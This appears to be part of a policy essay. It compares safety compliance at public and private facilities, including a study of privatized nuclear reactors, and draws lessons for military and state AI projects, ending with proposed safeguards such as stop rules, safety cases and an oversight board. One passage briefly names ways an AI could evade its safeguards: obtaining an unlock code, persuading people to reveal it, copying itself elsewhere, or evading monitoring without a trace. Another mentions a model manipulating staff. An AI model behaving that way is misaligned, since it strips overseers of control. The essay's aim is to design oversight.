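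| Water utilities | Formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 private power plants break the rules and regulators fine 30 of them. At the rates in the table, about 109 of 1,000 similar public plants would break the rules, but regulators would fine only about 26.

Teodoro and Konisky give three main reasons. Managers of public facilities answer to voters and politicians, who may care more about cheap water than about compliance. These managers also need political support to raise money for repairs, while a company can often pass the cost on to customers. Finally, regulators have few ways to punish public facilities, because fines fall on taxpayers and the Environmental Protection Agency cannot credibly threaten to shut down a body like the US Navy.

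The differences are modest, and they concern local utilities and hospitals more than secret national projects. Violations are only a rough measure of danger. Konisky warned against concluding that governments should privatize everything, because privatization can bring other problems, such as less accountability. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, find that forces outside managers' control affect violations at public sewage plants, and suggest that non-financial motives may sometimes make facility managers respond more strongly to regulators. Still, the gap was largest for monitoring rules, which is worrying for AI because a developer that doesn't monitor its systems may not know that it has lost control.

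Another study tests the fear that commercial pressure makes operators careless. Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same years. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affected every reactor.

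The reactors became safer under new owners. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. Hausman (2014), a summary for a London School of Economics blog, suggests that the same incentive explains the gains in both safety and output. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of profit whenever a safety problem forces it to shut down.

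Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in such research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when they excluded 2008 and 2009. The sales may therefore have done little to improve safety, but the study doesn't support the fear that they made reactors more dangerous.

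Most of the utilities that sold reactors in Hausman's study were themselves private, so it doesn't compare states with companies. She points out that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that the result probably depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. Without one, owners who can lose only what they own would take too few precautions.

Hausman's last caveat is especially relevant to AI. An owner who expects a plant to close soon may skip repairs because there will be no future profits to protect. An AI developer losing its commercial revenue would have the same reason to neglect safety. Even if a healthy company is more careful than a government, a failing one might not be, and governments would be most likely to take over AI funding when companies were failing.

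### What carries over to AI

The always/never problem applies almost unchanged to military AI. The Pentagon wants models that no vendor or enemy can switch off, and the president's memorandum of June 2026 also requires agencies to be able to correct them. A reliable off switch helps agencies correct a model but gives an enemy something to attack. The history of permissive action links suggests that armed forces will resist such a switch until political leaders insist on it.

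An officer whose AI agent broke into the wrong network would probably fear being blamed, and so would have the same reason to stay quiet as the officers at Malmstrom had.

However, permissive action links only have to stop people from unlocking a bomb, while the safeguards on an AI system may also have to stop the system itself, which might find the code, persuade someone to reveal it, or copy itself to a computer without those safeguards. A model that evades monitoring may also leave no obvious trace, whereas a bomber crash is hard to miss.

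AI also changes faster. The engineers who worried about fire could take years to win their argument because the weapons stayed in service for decades. Companies now replace their best AI models every few months, so a model might already be out of use by the time a safety team convinced the generals of its risks.

The results from civil industry apply to AI only if AI has similar safeguards. A nuclear operator loses money when a regulator closes an unsafe plant. No US regulator yet has comparable routine powers over frontier AI, and a model that occasionally misbehaves may still sell well.

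### Designing a careful state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features in case the US government centralizes AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Several of the features address failures like those of the Cold War.

| Past failure | Proposed safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Operators hid safety violations | A channel for objections, where a representative can speak for an anonymous employee before a panel | Nobody has tested whether whistleblower law protects people who use such channels |
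| Officials dismissed engineers' warnings | A board of technical experts that can block training runs | Experts disagree about AI risk, and many know little about its worst forms |
| Organizations judged their own safety | A team that only estimates risk, separate from the people who manage it | No established method exists for forecasting an AI catastrophe |
| Scientists misjudged a rival's progress | An intelligence unit separate from the people who build the AI | The unit might exaggerate threats to protect its own budget |

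The proposal also has an emergency channel for reporting dangerous capabilities to the president and the project's leaders. The channel is modeled on CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a rule that would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The staff member would contact a designated colleague, who would have to stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the final decision left to the board. A saboteur could use the rule to delay the project, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that requiring senior approval for any pause of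 more than an hour would limit the damage. The rule would give more people the power to stop a run than a system that reserves it for a ruler's most trusted officials.

The burden of proof would fall on the people who want to go ahead. Before starting a large training run, using a new model internally or giving it more access, they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for that purpose. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Nuclear regulators work in a similar way. In the US, reactor designers must show that the expected frequency of a large-scale core meltdown is less than once in 10,000 years. The Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade is equivalent to about 1% a year, which is 100 times that limit and for a far worse outcome.

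The project would also limit how much AI systems may speed up its own research. If they made it 30 times faster, people might have to do 30 times as much checking to keep up. A separate team, outside the most secret part of the project, would work on ways to verify an international agreement to slow down. Rivals have cooperated on verification before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking that neither side exceeded a treaty limit on nuclear tests.

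A single project could set its own thresholds for stopping without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore them, though competition from China would still be a concern. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants Congress to give the board binding authority. Most existing bodies that might serve as models have less power. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons plants, can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the Energy Department can reject them.

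Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for an AI system much more capable than today's, so following these rules would probably mean pausing, perhaps for a long time. A government that had started the project to beat China would have to give its own board the power to stop it, and then obey the board even when its intelligence agencies thought China was catching up.
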